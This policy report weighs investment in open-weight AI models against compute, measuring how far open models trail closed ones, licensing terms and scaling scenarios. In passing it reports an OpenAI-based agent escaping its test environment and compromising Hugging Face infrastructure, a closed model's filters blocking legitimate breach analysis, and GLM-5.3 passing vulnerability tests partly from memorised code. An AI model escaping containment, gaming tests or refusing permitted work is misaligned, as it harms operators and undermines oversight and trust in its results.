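# The strategic value of open-weight AI models under different scaling trajectories

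## Open weights, and the four investments compared

An open-weight AI model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Outsiders can use a closed model only through its owner's service. Governments and companies that rely on AI have to decide how much to spend on openly available models and the tools around them, and how much on compute, meaning the chips, data centres and power needed to train and run models. The decision is hard because it commits them for years, and nobody knows how fast the best models will improve or how closely the open ones will follow.

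### Weights, training and inference

A large language model consists of a very long list of numbers, called weights or parameters, and a fairly short program that combines them with the user's text. The program cuts the text into tokens (words or pieces of words), turns each token into numbers, multiplies these by the weights in layer after layer, and ends with a probability for every token that could come next. It picks one, adds it to the text and repeats the process. The weights contain whatever the model has learned about grammar, chemistry or computer code.

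Training sets a model's weights, which start as random values. The model guesses the next token in a passage of text, and an algorithm measures the error and shifts each weight slightly in the direction that would have reduced it. Developers repeat this over enormous quantities of text. Arcee AI, a small Silicon Valley company, needed 33 days for this first stage alone and staked much of its remaining cash on it, according to Mint's *The race to build an American alternative to cheap AI from China*. Later stages turn the text predictor into a useful assistant. Fine-tuning trains finished weights a little further for a particular purpose, using a smaller set of data such as a hospital's letters.

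Inference means running the finished model to get answers. The weights no longer change, but the chips must repeat the multiplications for every token of every answer. Training therefore costs a large sum once, while inference costs a small sum for each answer. Anyone who downloads open weights avoids the cost of training but pays for their own inference.

That second cost can be high. Kimi K3.1 Pro, whose weights the Beijing company Moonshot AI released in November 2026, has 2.8 trillion parameters and activates about 104 billion of them at a time (TechNode, *Moonshot AI releases Kimi K3.1 Pro model weights*, 2026). In this design, called a mixture of experts, the weights are divided into groups, and only a few groups work on any one token. This saves arithmetic, but the operator still has to store all the groups. The files of the previous version, Kimi K3, total 1.56 terabytes by programmer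 Simon Willison's count (2026), far more than an ordinary computer can hold in memory.

### What the holder of the weights can do

Anyone with the weights can run the model on their own machines, and most of the other advantages follow from that. They can keep confidential data on site, fine-tune the model, study its inner workings as it runs, use it offline, and stay on the same version for as long as they like. A customer of a closed service sends requests through an application programming interface (API) and accepts the owner's prices, rules and versions. When Anthropic retired two of its Claude models in 2026, every application that called them had to move to another model or stop working, according to AI Central's *What “Open-Weight AI” Means*.

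In the summer of 2026, an agent running on OpenAI's models escaped from its test environment and compromised part of the infrastructure of Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models. Hugging Face first tried to analyse the break-in with a closed model, but the model's safety filters blocked the work. It then did the analysis with an open-weight model from the Chinese developer Z.ai, keeping the sensitive data in-house. American Action Forum's *Rethinking the Open-source AI Debate* cites the case as evidence that open models are useful. It is only one case, but a lower price for the closed model would not have solved the problem.

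Whoever holds the weights also has to do work that the owner of a service would otherwise do. When Mistral, the leading French developer, released the weights of Mistral Large 4, it warned that the safeguards on its own servers do not come with the download, so teams hosting the model must build their own (iXBT, *Mistral открыла веса ИИ-модели с триллионом параметров*, 2026). In a survey of 1,411 developers in Mozilla's *The State of Open Source AI* (2026), 27 per cent named high infrastructure or compute costs as an obstacle to using open models, 26 per cent named security, privacy or compliance, and 24 per cent named maintenance, while only 17 per cent complained that the models were not good enough.

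*Beyond the Binary* (Özcan, Petropoulos and Reddel, 2025) stresses that nobody can recall a model's weights once others have copied them, and that users can strip out its built-in safeguards by fine-tuning it. The provider of a closed service can cut off a customer or change the model overnight. Anyone who holds the weights is free of that control, but a government may want somebody to have it.

### Degrees of openness

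Meinhardt, Nong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond DeepSeek*, describe openness as a gradient, and four degrees on it matter to a buyer.

| Degree | What outsiders get | Main limit | Current model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closed service | Answers, through an app or API | The owner controls price, rules and lifetime | GPT-6 Astra (OpenAI) |
| Open weights, restrictive licence | The weights, with conditions on some uses | Some users must negotiate or go without | Kimi K3.1 Pro (Moonshot AI) |
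| Open weights, free licence | The weights, with the right to use, change and resell them | Training data stays private | Gemma 4 (Google) |
| Data and code published as well | The weights and the means to retrace the training | Repeating the training still takes compute | K2 Horizon (IFM, Abu Dhabi) |

Free licences come mostly from software. Google released Gemma 4 under Apache 2.0 and Z.ai released GLM-5 under the MIT licence. Both are standard licences that allow almost any use, including commercial use, as long as the user keeps the copyright notice. Some releases, such as Amazon's Ergo, fall between these categories. Ergo, an open-weight model from December 2026, is free for commercial products but subject to the company's acceptable use policy, according to Anews' *Amazon unveils open-weight Ergo AI model, faster inference chip* (2026).

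Moonshot AI's licence for Kimi K3 is a good example of a restrictive one. It lets anyone use, copy, modify, fine-tune and sell the model without paying a fee, subject to two conditions that depend on size. The first applies to "Model as a Service" businesses, which give third parties access to a model with meaningful control over its inputs, parameters or training data. Such a business must sign a separate agreement with Moonshot AI before any commercial use if it and its affiliates have combined revenue of more than $20 million over any twelve months. Revenue from all sources counts, so any large cloud provider exceeds the threshold. The second condition requires commercial products with more than 100 million monthly users or $20 million in monthly revenue to display the name "Kimi K3". Neither condition applies to internal use. Metro Libre's *Moonshot AI publica los pesos abiertos de Kimi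 K3.1 Pro* lists the same two conditions for the newer model.

A ministry that runs Kimi for its own staff therefore owes Moonshot AI nothing, but a national cloud company that wants to host Kimi for thousands of small firms has to negotiate with a supplier in Beijing. Many buyers of open models hoped to avoid that kind of dependence.

Some developers have loosened their licences and others have tightened them. Meinhardt and colleagues reported in December 2025 that Chinese developers were loosening their terms: Alibaba limited some of its Qwen 2.5 models to research in 2024 but released Qwen3 under Apache 2.0, and DeepSeek went from a restricted licence for V3 to MIT for R1. Moonshot AI has since tightened its terms. Its K2 licence of July 2025 added only the duty to display the name, as Willison records, and K3 added the clause on hosting businesses a year later. The licence for Mistral's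 Devstral 2, from December 2025, is stricter still and gives no rights to a company with more than $20 million in monthly revenue. AI Central calls permissive licensing the default among the major developers, which may be true of most of them, but the strongest open-weight model, Kimi K3.1 Pro, is an exception. It had the best open-weight score on eight of nine public benchmarks in the comparison that Amazon (2026) published to launch Ergo, a rival product.

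How binding these terms are depends on enforcement. Özcan and colleagues point to allegations that the Chinese military used Meta's open-weight Llama models although the licence prohibited it. A company with assets and a legal department will usually comply, but a state or a criminal group may not.

The last row of the table comes closest to what "open source" means in software. Foster (2025), in *Openness in AI and downstream governance*, quotes the definition of open-source AI from the Open Source Initiative, which also maintains the standard definition for software. It requires that people be free to use the system for any purpose, study how it works, modify it and share it. Open weights under a free licence meet most of these requirements, but they limit study because outsiders can't check what went into the training. Mozilla examined sixteen notable open releases in August 2026 and found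 none with the information about training data that the definition requires. Critics call the looser use of the word "open washing". Foster takes the criticism seriously but adds that partial openness still has economic effects, since firms can cut costs and build skills with a model without seeing its training data.

Some developers release more than the weights. CNA's *Abu Dhabi AI institute releases fully open-source models with training data, code* describes K2 Horizon, a family of six models that the research institute IFM published in September 2026 along with the training data, code, methods and checkpoints (copies of the weights saved at intervals during training). The largest model has 375 billion parameters, about an eighth as many as Kimi K3.1 Pro.

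### Who faces the choice

The choice is hardest for middle powers, countries with real technical capacity that cannot match the United States or China in building the most capable models. They can rent closed models, mostly American, build on open weights, many of them Chinese, or try to produce their own. Renting exposes them to a foreign government's decisions. iXBT reports that the United States temporarily restricted the distribution of OpenAI's and Anthropic's models in June 2026, and that this raised demand for European alternatives. If the report is accurate, the risk is real.

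The United States has the best closed models and worries instead about the spread of Chinese open-weight ones. Meinhardt and colleagues found that Chinese base models accounted for 63 per cent of the new fine-tuned or derivative models on Hugging Face in September 2025. Anews reports that in November 2026 the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, recommended that the government restrict new deployments of Chinese open-weight models in sensitive applications unless independently evaluated safeguards are in place. American Action Forum objects that restrictions would leave American firms with fewer models to choose from and strengthen the dominant closed suppliers. Washington therefore has to decide whether to discourage the Chinese models, pay for American ones, or do both.

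Chinese developers work under American export controls on advanced chips, which Meinhardt and colleagues connect with the developers' preference for models that are cheap to train and run. Open release has given these developers users and standing abroad, but it is much less clear how they will earn money from it. Meinhardt and colleagues also see no guarantee that the Chinese government will keep supporting open release.

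Companies that build on models face a smaller version of the problem. AT&T has replaced closed models with open ones, some of them Chinese, for particular workloads. The American Action Forum reports that open models account for about a quarter of AT&T's AI usage and that the company expects the share to reach 80 per cent over time.

### The four investments

**Training from scratch** means paying for the data, engineers and computing time needed to build a model without starting from an existing one. A public consortium in Switzerland trained a national model this way on public supercomputers and, as Mozilla notes, released the weights, data and training code. The full cost of such a project is hard to state because part of it is in the supercomputers' budget. Private developers' funding gives some idea of the sums. Mint reports that the American start-up Reflection AI raised more than $2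 billion before it had released any open model, whereas Arcee AI managed with far less.

**Adaptation** means paying to fine-tune, test and host open weights that somebody else trained. The national programme AI Singapore trained its first SEA-LION models, which were small models for South-East Asian languages, from scratch, and later versions build on open weights from Google and Alibaba. Singapore's government committed S$70 million to its wider language-model programme in December 2023. AT&T's move to open models also counts as adaptation, even where it uses the weights unchanged.

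**Shared tools, datasets and standards** include software for running models, training data, common tests, and common formats that let users swap one model for another. Many users need them, but no single user has much reason to pay for them. Ai2, a non-profit research institute in Seattle, began a series of such releases in November 2026, with tools for training models and building research agents. The series included Olmicro, five small models released with their training code and checkpoints, which let researchers study how models learn using modest compute, according to Ai2's *Introducing Olmicro*. In 2025 the US National Science Foundation and the chipmaker Nvidia together pledged $152 million to Ai2 for open models and infrastructure for science.

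**Buying compute** means paying for chips, data centres and the power to run them, whichever models they serve. Canada's 2024 federal budget set aside C$2 billion over five years for domestic AI compute. The government's 2026 AI strategy pairs this investment with open-source AI, which it presents as a way out of dependence on a few proprietary systems, according to Legal 500's *The Prevalence Of Open Models In AI* (2026).

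Programmes often combine the four investments. For Genesis-Science-1, a planned American open-weight model for scientific work, Arcee AI is to secure the compute and train the model, while US Department of Energy national laboratories contribute data, research tasks and evaluations (Arcee AI, 2026). The investments also depend on one another. Training from scratch needs compute, while adaptation needs at least enough compute for inference and relies on somebody else continuing to train and publish models. A government choosing among them is therefore deciding where to spend additional money.

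Spending on openness covers adaptation, shared tools, and training from scratch if the developer publishes the weights. The Tony Blair Institute, a British policy organisation, argues that such spending pays off in every plausible future. Does it keep its value whether the best models stop improving or improve rapidly as developers spend more on compute, and whether open-weight models keep pace with them or fall behind?

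## How far open-weight models trail the best closed ones

Most estimates from 2026 put the best open-weight models three to seven months behind the best closed ones. The estimates differ mainly because researchers test different skills and calculate the gap in different ways. The choice of method alone can add two months to the estimate.

### Counting the months

Measuring a lag takes a single scale on which old and new models, open and closed, all have a score. Researchers usually build one by merging results from many benchmarks, which are standard sets of questions or tasks, into a combined index. They take an open-weight model's score S and the date D on which its developer published the weights. Then they look for T, the earliest date on which any closed model scored S or higher. The lag is the difference:

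lag = D − T

Raschka (2026), in *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?*, applied this rule to the Progress Index of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models. Moonshot AI published the weights of Kimi K3.1 Pro on 4 November 2026, and the model scored 337. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached that level on 1 September, so the lag at release was 64 days. By 3 December it had grown to 93 days because no stronger open-weight model had appeared. The lag grows by one day every day until somebody releases a better open model, so it is shortest on release day.

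Among the other flagship models in Raschka's count, Meta's Llama 3.1 405B trailed by 71 days, Kimi K3 by 95 and DeepSeek-R1 by 130. Amazon's Ergo, the strongest American open-weight model, trailed by 175 days. An organisation that rules out Chinese models therefore faces roughly twice the lag.

A short lag can coincide with a large capability gap, which is the difference in points between the best closed and best open models on a given date. According to *How far behind is open-source AI?* (yaroslavvb, 2026), Z.ai's GLM-5.2 scored 51 on another Artificial Analysis index in June 2026, 3.4 months after GPT-5.4 reached that level. But Claude Fable 5 was already out by then and scored 60. The faster the best closed models improve, the larger the gap in points for a given lag.

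### Epoch AI's estimates

The research organisation Epoch AI combines many benchmarks into its Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). In October 2025 it estimated that open-weight models had trailed the best closed ones by an average of three months and about 7 ECI points since January 2023. It repeated the analysis for 1 January to 28 May 2026 and found a lag of four months and a gap of 8 points, with a 90 per cent confidence interval of 7 to 11 points.

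Epoch AI averages the lag over days instead of counting from release dates. For each day, it takes the open-weight model with the highest score so far and finds the most recent date on which the best model at the time was not significantly better. To test significance, it draws random samples from its benchmark scores, recalculates the index for each sample, and checks how often the open model scores higher. The open model counts as having caught up if it scores higher in at least 5 per cent of the samples.

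This test is lenient. An open model can lose 19 comparisons out of 20 and still pass, and noisier scores make passing easier. When Epoch required the open model to score strictly higher than the closed one, the lag rose from four months to six.

The gap in points also suggests a lag closer to six months. Epoch AI finds that the best models' scores have risen by 14 points a year since September 2024, a rate at which gaining 8 points takes almost seven months. Epoch compares the 8-point gap to the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5, which OpenAI released eight and a half months apart. Four months is therefore best read as the low end of what Epoch's evidence supports.

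The rise from three months to four is weak evidence that the lag is growing, because the earlier figure is an average over almost three years and the later one covers only five months. Epoch gives two reasons both figures may be too low. Open-weight models tend to do worse on private benchmarks than on public ones, perhaps because their developers tune them more to the public tests. Closed developers also don't always release their best models.

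The gap varies by skill. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models*, a running list of its findings, covers a test of spatial reasoning based on 60 photos of half-built IKEA furniture. The best scores rose from 28 to 80 per cent in ten months, and open-weight models were about seven months behind.

### Cyber tasks

Government testers have studied the lag most closely in hacking, because it shows how long defenders have before anyone can download a model with hacking skills that only closed models have today. Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) published its first such comparison, *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, in July 2026. It covers two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek V4-Pro, and two kinds of test.

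One test has 70 narrow tasks, such as finding a flaw in a program or breaking a cipher. A data analyst with little security knowledge could do the easiest, while the hardest usually take an expert with ten years of experience. Each model had five attempts at each task. At all four levels of difficulty, GLM-5.2 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 and GPT-5.3-Codex, which came out four months before it. DeepSeek V4-Pro matched a model released five months before it.

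The other test is a set of simulated networks in which a model must carry out a whole attack on its own. The main example has 32 steps across about 20 machines, and AISI estimates it would take a human expert roughly 20 hours. Here GLM-5.2 got only as far as Claude Opus 4.5, released almost seven months earlier. It kept pace with Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. DeepSeek V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and was not the leading closed model for cyber tasks even when it came out.

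Overall, AISI estimates that open-weight models trail the best closed ones by four to seven months in hacking. Its internal tests of open-weight models from January to September 2025 had shown a lag of six to ten months. AISI treats the simulated attacks as weaker evidence because there are few of them, and a model that stalls may be planning poorly over a long task as much as hacking poorly. AISI may also have slightly underestimated the open models, since it made no special effort to get their best performance. The results don't carry over to other skills.

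AISI warned that its result could not predict whether open models would match the jump that two closed models, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview and OpenAI's GPT-5.5, had made in April 2026. Results for Z.ai's next model, GLM-5.3, partly answer that question. Fasano, Fleischer and colleagues (2026), in *GLM-5.3 and the spread of advanced cyber capabilities*, found that it could build complete attacks on its own, as Mythos Preview had done about five months before. They work for Anthropic, a competitor of Z.ai. On Epoch's separate index for cyber skills, GLM-5.3 scored as high as the best closed models had six to seven months earlier (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*, October 2026). AISI's July figure and Epoch's October figure come from different tests, so they can't show whether the lag grew between July and October.

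A few results don't fit this range. GLM-5.3 scored 84.5 per cent on CyberGym, a test of finding known security flaws, beating Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, according to Axios' *A Chinese lab's new model is nearly as good at hacking* (2026). But it trailed both on ExploitBench, which tests whether a model can turn a flaw into a working attack. The closed models' remaining lead in cyber tasks seems to be mostly on these harder, longer jobs. When AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), ran Kimi K3 on ExploitBench, it beat GLM-5.2 but trailed the leading American models by a wide margin, as The Decoder reports. Because the benchmark has only 41 tasks, CAISI attached a wider margin of error to Kimi's overall cyber score.

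### What makes the figures misleading

A model can score well on a test because it has seen the material before. Irregular, a security company, asked GLM-5.3 to find flaws that testers had planted in open-source code. Help Net Security's *Open-weight AI model GLM-5.3 cheated its way to correct answers* (2026) reports that code the model had reconstructed from memory contributed to about 80 per cent of the successful runs that Irregular examined. Irregular had seen closed models do the same, so memorisation inflates scores on both sides and distorts the measured lag only if open models depend on it more.

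The Israeli firm A Security tested models on newly generated web applications with planted flaws, which no model could have trained on. DeepSeek V4.1 Flash found 93 per cent of the flaws per run and GLM-5.3 found 86 per cent, matching or beating five closed models from Google, xAI and OpenAI, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Chinese AI Models Top Vulnerability Discovery New Test*. This result counts against the view that open models owe their scores to memorisation. But A Security tested no Anthropic models and ran every model inside its own hacking system, so the ranking may not hold in other setups.

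The choice of benchmark affects the measured lag at least as much as memorisation does. Raschka's index puts Llama 3.1 405B 71 days behind the closed models of its time. *Is the gap between open and closed models growing?* reports that on WeirdML, a test built from unusual machine-learning problems, the same model only matched GPT-4, which was more than a year old. Relying on a single index can also mislead forecasters. In *A Frontier Open Source LLM Will Be Released On 3rd December 2026*, Dborin (2026) half-jokingly extended the trend on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index and found that the lag would reach zero on that date. He then repeated the calculation for 18 separate benchmarks and found that the average lag had stayed almost flat, at just under five months. Raschka measured a lag of 93 days on 3 December 2026.

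It is probably too early to say that open models are weak at long tasks in general. AISI's simulated attacks suggest that open models fall further behind as the work gets longer, but the analyst firm RedMonk found that Kimi K3 often led on benchmarks for long-running agents. Kimi K3 came tenth on another index of practical agent work. Both Kimi K3 results appear in @IT's *企業が使うAIモデル、1年半で6割超が「中国製」に*.

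Estimates based on publicly available models understate the lag when developers delay or withhold their best closed models, because they start counting too late. Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners at first, and Axios reports that some American developers have slowed releases because of security risks. If closed developers hold back more of their best work, the measured lag will shrink even if open models do not improve.

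The measured lag also depends on whether it ends when an open model is announced or when its weights are published. Abdullahi reported in *China's Z.ai Claims GLM-5.3 Rivals Top US Models in Coding, Cybersecurity* that Z.ai announced GLM-5.3 in August 2026 but delayed publishing the weights while it finished safety work. According to @IT, RedMonk found that such delays have become longer overall and that the reasons for them have shifted from safety checks towards business decisions. Part of the lag is therefore time when a developer has the model but has not yet released it.

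### How open developers catch up

Developers who follow others don't have to find out for themselves what works. In September 2024, OpenAI showed with o1-preview that training a model to reason at length before answering could improve it a great deal. Four months later, DeepSeek released R1 and described its training in a public paper, which other developers could build on. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) argues that nobody used R1 itself for economically valuable work, and that GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3 are the first open models able to do many of the coding jobs that made Anthropic commercially successful.

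The compute needed for a given level of capability also falls over time, as developers find better designs, better data and better training methods. Epoch AI's estimates of training compute, which count the arithmetic operations used in training, show how much:

| Model | Released | Weights | Training compute (10²⁴ operations) | ECI score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4 (OpenAI) | March 2023 | Closed | 21 | 126 |
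| DeepSeek-V3 | December 2024 | Open | 3.3 | 133 |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet (Anthropic) | February 2025 | Closed | 33 | 142 |
| DeepSeek-R1, updated version | May 2025 | Open | 4.0 | 142 |
| Grok 4 (xAI) | July 2025 | Closed | 500 (speculative) | 147 |
| GPT-5 (OpenAI) | August 2025 | Closed | 66 (speculative) | 150 |
| Kimi K2.5 (Moonshot AI) | January 2026 | Open | 5.8 | 148 |
| DeepSeek V4-Pro | April 2026 | Open | 9.7 | None |

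DeepSeek-V3 came out 21 months after GPT-4 and scored higher with about a sixth of the compute. The updated R1 matched Claude 3.7 Sonnet's score after three months, with about an eighth of the compute. These are estimates, and equal scores on an index don't prove that two models are equally useful, but the differences are too large for measurement error alone to explain.

DeepSeek V4-Pro used the most compute of the Chinese models in the table, but less than half as much as GPT-4 had three years earlier, about a seventh of the estimate for GPT-5 and about a fiftieth of the estimate for Grok 4. Epoch's data also include a larger Chinese model, Alibaba's Qwen3-Max, at a speculative 15 × 10²⁴ operations, but it is closed. The figures predate Kimi K3 and K3.1 Pro, and given the size of K3.1 Pro, Moonshot AI has probably used a good deal more compute since.

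Closed developers can use the same efficiency gains, and they have more compute to apply them to. That would explain why open models follow the frontier without overtaking it.

Z.ai says it made GLM-5.3 by keeping the base model of GLM-5.2 and training it further in longer and more varied task environments, the journalists Baptista and Chen reported. This was cheaper than repeating the long first stage of training on text, and GLM-5.3 still had the strongest cyber skills of any open model Irregular had tested. This later training also needs chips, but a developer can repeat it every few months.

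### Distillation

Distillation means training one model on the outputs of a stronger one. A developer sends many questions to a closed model through its API, saves the answers, and trains its own model to produce similar ones. Without these answers, the developer would have to pay experts to write solutions or use compute to let its model find them by trial and error.

The White House and Anthropic accuse Chinese developers of distilling closed models on a large scale without permission. According to Tom's Hardware's *Beijing’s AI ambitions are under threat*, many people believe that distillation explains most of the Chinese progress, but several leading Chinese developers deny it. The dispute matters for the lag because a developer that only copies can never overtake the model it copies from, and loses its source if the owner cuts off access.

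A White House memorandum of 23 April 2026 argues that models distilled in this way look comparable on selected benchmarks but don't match the full performance of the original. If so, public benchmarks understate the lag. The Decoder suggests that distillation may be why Kimi K3 did so much worse than American models on hard hacking tasks. Less compute or less training on hacking would also explain this result.

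Lebovic (2026) replies in *Chinese models are sometimes better, even if they're distilled* that the memorandum's claim was true a few months earlier but no longer holds consistently, and gives the cyber skills of Z.ai's GLM-5.1 as an example. GLM-5.3 is even harder to explain by distillation alone. It came close to Anthropic's Mythos Preview within about five months, although Anthropic had restricted access to that model, so Z.ai could not easily have collected its answers. Z.ai could have learned from other models, since OpenAI sold access to GPT-5.5 from April, but Z.ai's own account of how it trained GLM-5.3 is at least plausible. Nobody outside these companies can say how much of their progress comes from distillation.

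### What could lengthen the lag

In 2024 Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security, a Washington think tank, wrote in a comment to the US government that rising cost and growing secrecy might lengthen the lag. Cost and secrecy have both increased since then. Epoch estimates that GPT-5 used three times as much training compute as GPT-4, and Grok 4 more than twenty times as much. Its estimates for these newer models are guesses, and it gives no figure for GPT-5.5, Claude Opus 4.7 or Gemini 3.1 Pro.

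The lag grew little, if at all. AISI found that it shrank for cyber tasks between 2025 and mid-2026, Dborin found it flat across 18 benchmarks, and Epoch found that it grew by at most a month. Falling compute needs seem to have offset much of the rising cost. Secrecy about methods mattered less than Withers feared, partly because open developers published their own methods and partly because anyone who could buy access to a closed model could learn from its answers. Withers wrote only that the lag might grow, so these findings don't refute him, but they do show that high costs and secrecy are not enough to make it grow.

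Closed developers are now trying to protect their models' answers as well. Tom's Hardware reports that Anthropic strengthened its defences against distillation in October 2026, and that developers increasingly hide the step-by-step reasoning, which is the most useful part for a student model to copy. DeepSeek is reportedly struggling with the change. These defences are only partial, because a company selling answers to millions of customers can't easily tell which of them are collecting training data.

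Chips may be the more serious obstacle. Chinese developers got around American export controls partly by renting chips in data centres elsewhere in Asia, and the US Department of Commerce has tightened its rules on such rentals. Z.ai has reportedly postponed releases because it has less access to advanced chips. Huawei's chips are a weak substitute so far. According to Tom's Hardware, Huawei's upcoming Ascend 950DT performs about 2 quadrillion low-precision operations per second, compared with 50 quadrillion for Nvidia's Rubin. Huawei can make up some of the difference by using more chips, if it can manufacture enough.

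Tom's Hardware concludes that Chinese models might fall up to nine months behind, while Mozilla estimated three to six months in September 2026. Tom's Hardware gives no calculation for its figure, but it cites a wide gap in November on the Artificial Analysis Intelligence Index, where Claude Fable 5.2 scored 65 and Kimi K3.1 Pro scored 47. However, Artificial Analysis had recently changed the index in a way that lowered the Chinese scores somewhat.

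By Raschka's count, Kimi K3.1 Pro trailed the best closed models by 64 days at release, compared with 95 for Kimi K3, so there is no sign of a slowdown yet. But Moonshot AI probably did most of the training before the rental rules tightened. If the new restrictions work, their effect should appear in the open-weight models of 2027.

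## Four scaling trajectories, and which uses need the best model

Four scaling trajectories, meaning possible paths of progress as spending on compute grows, cover most of what forecasters expect. They differ in how fast the best closed models improve and how far open models lag behind them. In a slowdown, the best models improve little however much their developers spend. With a steady lag, the best models keep improving and open models stay a fixed time behind. With a widening lag, the best models keep improving and open models fall further behind. In an acceleration, AI systems do much of the work of AI research, and the best models improve faster and faster.

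### Why a steady lag can hide a growing gap

Suppose open-weight models retrace the path of the closed ones with a delay. The best open model then scores today what the best closed model scored one lag ago, and the capability gap is whatever the closed models have gained since:

gap ≈ speed × lag

Speed is the number of index points that the best models gain in a year. On Epoch AI's index it is about 15 (Epoch's own estimate is 14). At that speed, a four-month lag is a gap of 5 points. If the speed doubles and the lag stays at four months, the gap grows to 10 points, and a comparison in months alone would miss the change.

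| Trajectory | Speed (points a year) | Lag (months) | Gap (points) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slowdown | 3 | 4 | 1 |
| Steady lag | 15 | 4 | 5 |
| Widening lag | 15 | 9 | 11 |
| Acceleration | 30 | 4 | 10 |

Only the figures for a steady lag rest on measurements. The nine-month lag is the upper end of what Tom's Hardware expects for Chinese models, and the speeds for a slowdown and an acceleration are illustrative. Doubling the speed of progress weakens the position of open models about as much as more than doubling the lag. The damage also grows if the acceleration lasts. If the speed doubles every year, so does the capability gap, even though open models stay exactly four months behind.

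In a slowdown, by contrast, measuring the lag in months makes the gap look larger than it is. At 3 points a year, an open model that trails by 2 points is eight months behind, but 2 points is only a quarter of the difference between GPT-5 and GPT-5.5.

The formula is rough. It gives 5 points for a four-month lag, while Epoch AI measured 8. For the six-month lag from Epoch's stricter test, it gives 7.5.

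### The evidence of 2026

Grogan (2026), in *The End of the Foundation Model Era*, argues for the slowdown. By his figures, the step from GPT-2 to GPT-3 raised scores on language tests by 20 to 60 percentage points, while the step from GPT-3 to GPT-4 raised them by 15 to 20 points, at well over ten times the training cost. Scores on MMLU, a test of general knowledge, rose from roughly 70 to 86 per cent. But no test score can pass 100 per cent, so later models have less room to gain. GPT-4 made fewer than half as many mistakes on MMLU as GPT-3, which doesn't suggest that progress is flattening. On Epoch's index, which doesn't stop at 100, GPT-5 scored 150 in August 2025 and GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159 in April 2026, a rate of 13 points a year, which is close to the average since 2024.

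Most estimates put the lag of open models at three to seven months, which fits the steady trajectory. Arguments that the lag will widen rely mainly on forecasts about chips and distillation. Anton Leicht, a fellow at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, told the 80,000 Hours podcast that the American lead over other countries might realistically be closer to twelve months than to four or six. Government policy can also add to the lag. According to Asterisk's *Beware the Permanent Periphery*, a 2026 executive order gives the US government exclusive access to new frontier models for up to 30 days before their public release.

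Raschka's figures contain a hint of acceleration. Claude Fable 5 first reached 323 on 9 June 2026, and the best public closed model stayed below 337 through the end of August. By 3 December the best score was 368. The top score therefore rose by less than 14 points in the first twelve weeks and more than 31 in the next thirteen. A single strong release can produce this pattern, though, so it would take several more quarters to establish a trend. On 3 December, Kimi K3.1 Pro was only 93 days behind the leader but 31 points short.

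Some commentators are far more confident. Francis (2026), who runs a company that sells AI to police forces, writes that current models have brought the industry very close to recursive self-improvement, in which AI drives its own further development better than human researchers could, but he offers no measurement. Grogan, writing within six months of Francis, thinks the era of gains from ever-larger training runs is over.

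### Threshold uses and competitive uses

How much this matters to a buyer depends on what the model is for. A threshold use is one for which any model above a certain level is good enough, such as copying dates and amounts from invoices into a database. A buyer who relies on open models has to wait about one lag longer for a model that reaches that level, but after that, better closed models wouldn't improve the results.

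A use is competitive if its value depends on how the user's model compares with rivals' models. For example, a trading firm whose software spots a mispriced share a moment after everyone else's earns nothing from it, however good the software is. In such uses, a capability gap puts the user of the weaker model at a disadvantage for as long as the gap lasts.

**Document processing** is the clearest threshold use. ORF Middle East, a think tank, claims that Chinese open-weight models have crossed the "sufficiency threshold" for most enterprise workloads. This is a judgement rather than a measurement, but it fits an earlier finding by Epoch AI, from August 2025, that models small enough for consumer graphics chips match the best models from at most a year before. However, the threshold can rise when documents come from an opponent. Detecting forged receipts, unlike sorting honest tax returns,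 gets harder whenever the forgers' tools improve. Leicht warns that AI-written regulatory filings and legal challenges could overwhelm a government whose own AI is weaker.

**Coding** shows that the threshold can rise. If the newest open models can do as much commercial coding as Cloutier and colleagues think, a company that wants an internal booking system can use one of them. But customers who see what the newest closed models build will start to expect the same from their suppliers, so a software firm that sells to them will have to keep up with its competitors.

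**Scientific research** is harder to classify. Analysing a hospital's patient data only needs a model above a certain threshold, and once somebody publishes a discovery, everyone can use it. Competing for a patent or a new drug is a race, but the model is still only part of the work. Leicht points out that somebody has to test the cures and build the plants that make them. A country with good laboratories and a slightly older model may lose little if laboratories and trials are the bottleneck, but it may lose a lot if models do much of the experimental design and each discovery speeds up the next.

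**Cyber defence** comes closest to a pure race. When an open-source project publishes a security fix, attackers can read it and work out the flaw before users receive the update. Epoch AI reported in October 2026 that GLM-5.3 had turned such fixes for the Firefox browser into working attacks on six releases, at roughly $1,000 each. Anyone can download GLM-5.3, so defenders have to assume that attackers have it. To look for flaws before attackers with open models can find them, a defender needs a stronger closed model. By late May 2026, after Anthropic and OpenAI had limited access to their strongest cyber models, a handful of American firms officially had a head start of two months, according to Asterisk. Some defensive work still only needs a model above a certain threshold, such as analysing a break-in afterwards, which Hugging Face did with an open model.

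**Military planning** looks competitive by definition. Francis notes that armed forces have used language models for targeting in Iran and that US Cyber Command's AI budget grew by 2,660 per cent in one year. He expects the country with the best AI to end up with the best ships, aircraft and drones. But an army also needs a model it can rely on. In February 2026 the US government designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk after the company refused to drop its bans on using Claude for lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. Grogan concludes that a government is better off holding the weights, since no supplier can then withdraw the model. A defence ministry may reasonably accept a weaker model for that reason, at least for translation and supply lists. Using a weaker model to plan operations is riskier if the enemy has a better one.

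### How much work uses less than the best model

Good figures on the division between the two kinds of use are scarce. The most specific comes from AT&T, which expects open models to reach 80 per cent of its AI usage. If it is right, most of its AI work is threshold work that open models can do. However, this is one company's plan, and a routine summary counts as much as a decision worth millions in a measure of usage.

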